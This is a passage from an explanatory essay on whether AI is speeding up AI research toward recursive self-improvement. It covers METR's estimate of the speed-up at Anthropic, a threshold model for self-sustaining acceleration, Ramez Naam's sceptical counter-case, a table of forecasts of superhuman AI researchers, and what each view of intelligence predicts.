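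Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but accepts that they make METR's work harder to verify. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to determine by how much.

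According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic earlier estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher partly because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is also small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate.

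If METR is right, AI has contributed substantially to developing better AI, which is what recursive self-improvement in the broad sense requires. But the finding does not show that the process can keep accelerating. AI might have doubled the speed of research once, by taking over the tasks it does best, and be unable to speed it up much further. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

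### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as people and computing power. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. In their model, it requires that

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research inputs grow. The paper assumes that both triple every year, so the return is 1. It also uses past data in which doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. The acceleration then sustains itself if those 4.5 points at least double the amount of research, which works out to about 15 percent more research for each ECI point.

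To see how close AI companies are to this threshold, the paper compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made the staff more than nine times as productive. The authors think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

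These numbers are rough, and small changes to them can reverse the result. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. If that is right and inputs grow at the same rate as before, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, so a gain of 9 percent would be enough. But if algorithms improve threefold a year while research inputs grow ninefold, the threshold rises to about 31 percent. Inputs may be growing faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

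The benefit of each point may also be rising. In informal polls that METR reviewed, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. If research output had doubled too, the newer model would meet the paper's threshold only if it scored no more than about five points above the earlier one. But METR considers these polls very weak evidence, and faster coding does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

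Two of the paper's authors discuss it in a METR research note (2026). They don't find the evidence for any possible bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Naam's case against a runaway

Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the main figures in Cunningham and colleagues' paper imply that less than a doubling would be enough. He expects AI to improve very quickly and to become superhuman in areas where computers can check answers, such as formal mathematics, but he doubts that self-improvement will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

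Naam's best evidence comes from OpenAI's record of its models' performance on internal research tasks. The models succeeded without human help on 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. But Naam extrapolates from benchmarks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed at the same rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long.

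Naam acknowledges that the tasks in OpenAI's records differ from those in METR's test, so the two lengths are not directly comparable. Results can also stay flat while models improve, if researchers give better models harder work. A 15-minute job that requires a good understanding of an unfamiliar program may be much harder than a routine job of the same length. His data also end in July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Still, a system that needs help with one in seven very short tasks is far from able to run a research project by itself.

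His findings are compatible with METR's. An AI that often needs correction can still double the speed of research if checking its work takes less time than doing the work. METR reports that AI helps Anthropic mostly as an assistant, although it sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

A further criticism draws on a finding by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, reported in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress has required more research spending. They infer that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In Jones's model of research, this alone does not rule out faster progress.

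### Comparing the forecasts

METR's assessment soon changed some forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, responded. The group forecasts when there will be a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had put the chance of the acceleration that occurred at only about 4 percent.

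The table compares these forecasts with others. It includes a prediction that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made in an interview in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and gives the probability that Cunningham and colleagues cite for it. It also includes a 2025 METR survey about *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
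|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts surveyed by METR | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters surveyed by METR | August 2025 | The same | 8% |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | An AI can build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | 35–65% |
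| *Quickly, There’s No Time* | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from definitions. An AI that can do all AI research might be unable to do the work of a doctor or a diplomat, so the AI Futures Project can consistently give different dates for an AI that can do all AI research and one that can do those other jobs too. A tripling of the growth of effective compute is a third event, which could happen before or after people leave the research process.

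The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) adds to the confusion. According to the METR note, some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI development, some only to feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, and others only to a process without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the last definition and says the company is "not there yet". Someone who counts any feedback could conclude that RSI began at the same company years ago.

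Most of the remaining disagreement comes from different beliefs about how much each improvement in AI will help with the next. The AI Futures Project expects an AI that can do all of AI research to lead quickly to much more capable systems. Naam expects diminishing returns to prevent a runaway even if research becomes fully automatic. They could agree on how capable today's models are and still expect very different things in 2030. *Quickly, There's No Time* also reports much discussion of "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas, as the main remaining reason AI research needs people. If AI acquires it soon, the forecasts with earlier dates become more likely.

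None of the forecasts in the table depends on whether intelligence has a maximum, since all the predicted events would occur well before AI reached any limit set by physics. A ceiling would matter if it were close to the human level or applied to a skill that AI research needs. For example, if models cannot learn research taste from any available data, they might keep getting better at programming and mathematics but never replace researchers. Cunningham and colleagues think that rapid progress in such easily checked skills is more likely in the near term than rapid progress in all skills.

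Forecasts also differ in what they assume people will do. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies paused development, progress could fall behind these dates even if AI had not reached a technical limit or run into diminishing returns.

### What each side should predict

Someone who accepts that intelligence has a maximum should predict that AI progress will eventually level off. This belief alone is no reason to expect human-level AI any later, or to doubt that RSI will occur. In the worked example, even a ceiling at ten times the human level delays human-level AI by only weeks.

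The repaired objection supports a much bolder prediction. If the ceiling is near the human level, AI should catch up with the best researchers and then fail to move far ahead of them, even with more computing power and better algorithms. Stronger evidence for this than a plateau on one benchmark would be several different kinds of AI levelling off at about the same point on tests that still leave room for better answers. A single plateau would not confirm the prediction, since the benchmark might be too easy. If AI systems began to do open-ended research much better than any person, the objector should give up the claim that the ceiling is near the human level.

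Someone who accepts the pattern-finding view should expect AI systems to help improve AI, as they already do, before they match people at everything. On this view, the help should come first in tasks where a system can quickly check whether its guesses were right, such as speeding up code, and later in tasks such as choosing a research direction. If AI became good at choosing research directions while still failing at routine programming, that would count against this expectation.

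The view of intelligence as pattern-finding gives no reason to think that an intelligence explosion is likely, and no estimate of when one would happen. It is compatible with AI research doubling in speed and then staying at that speed, and also with research that keeps getting faster for years. To judge which is more likely, its supporters need the same evidence as everyone else, especially measurements of how much each new model speeds up work on the next.
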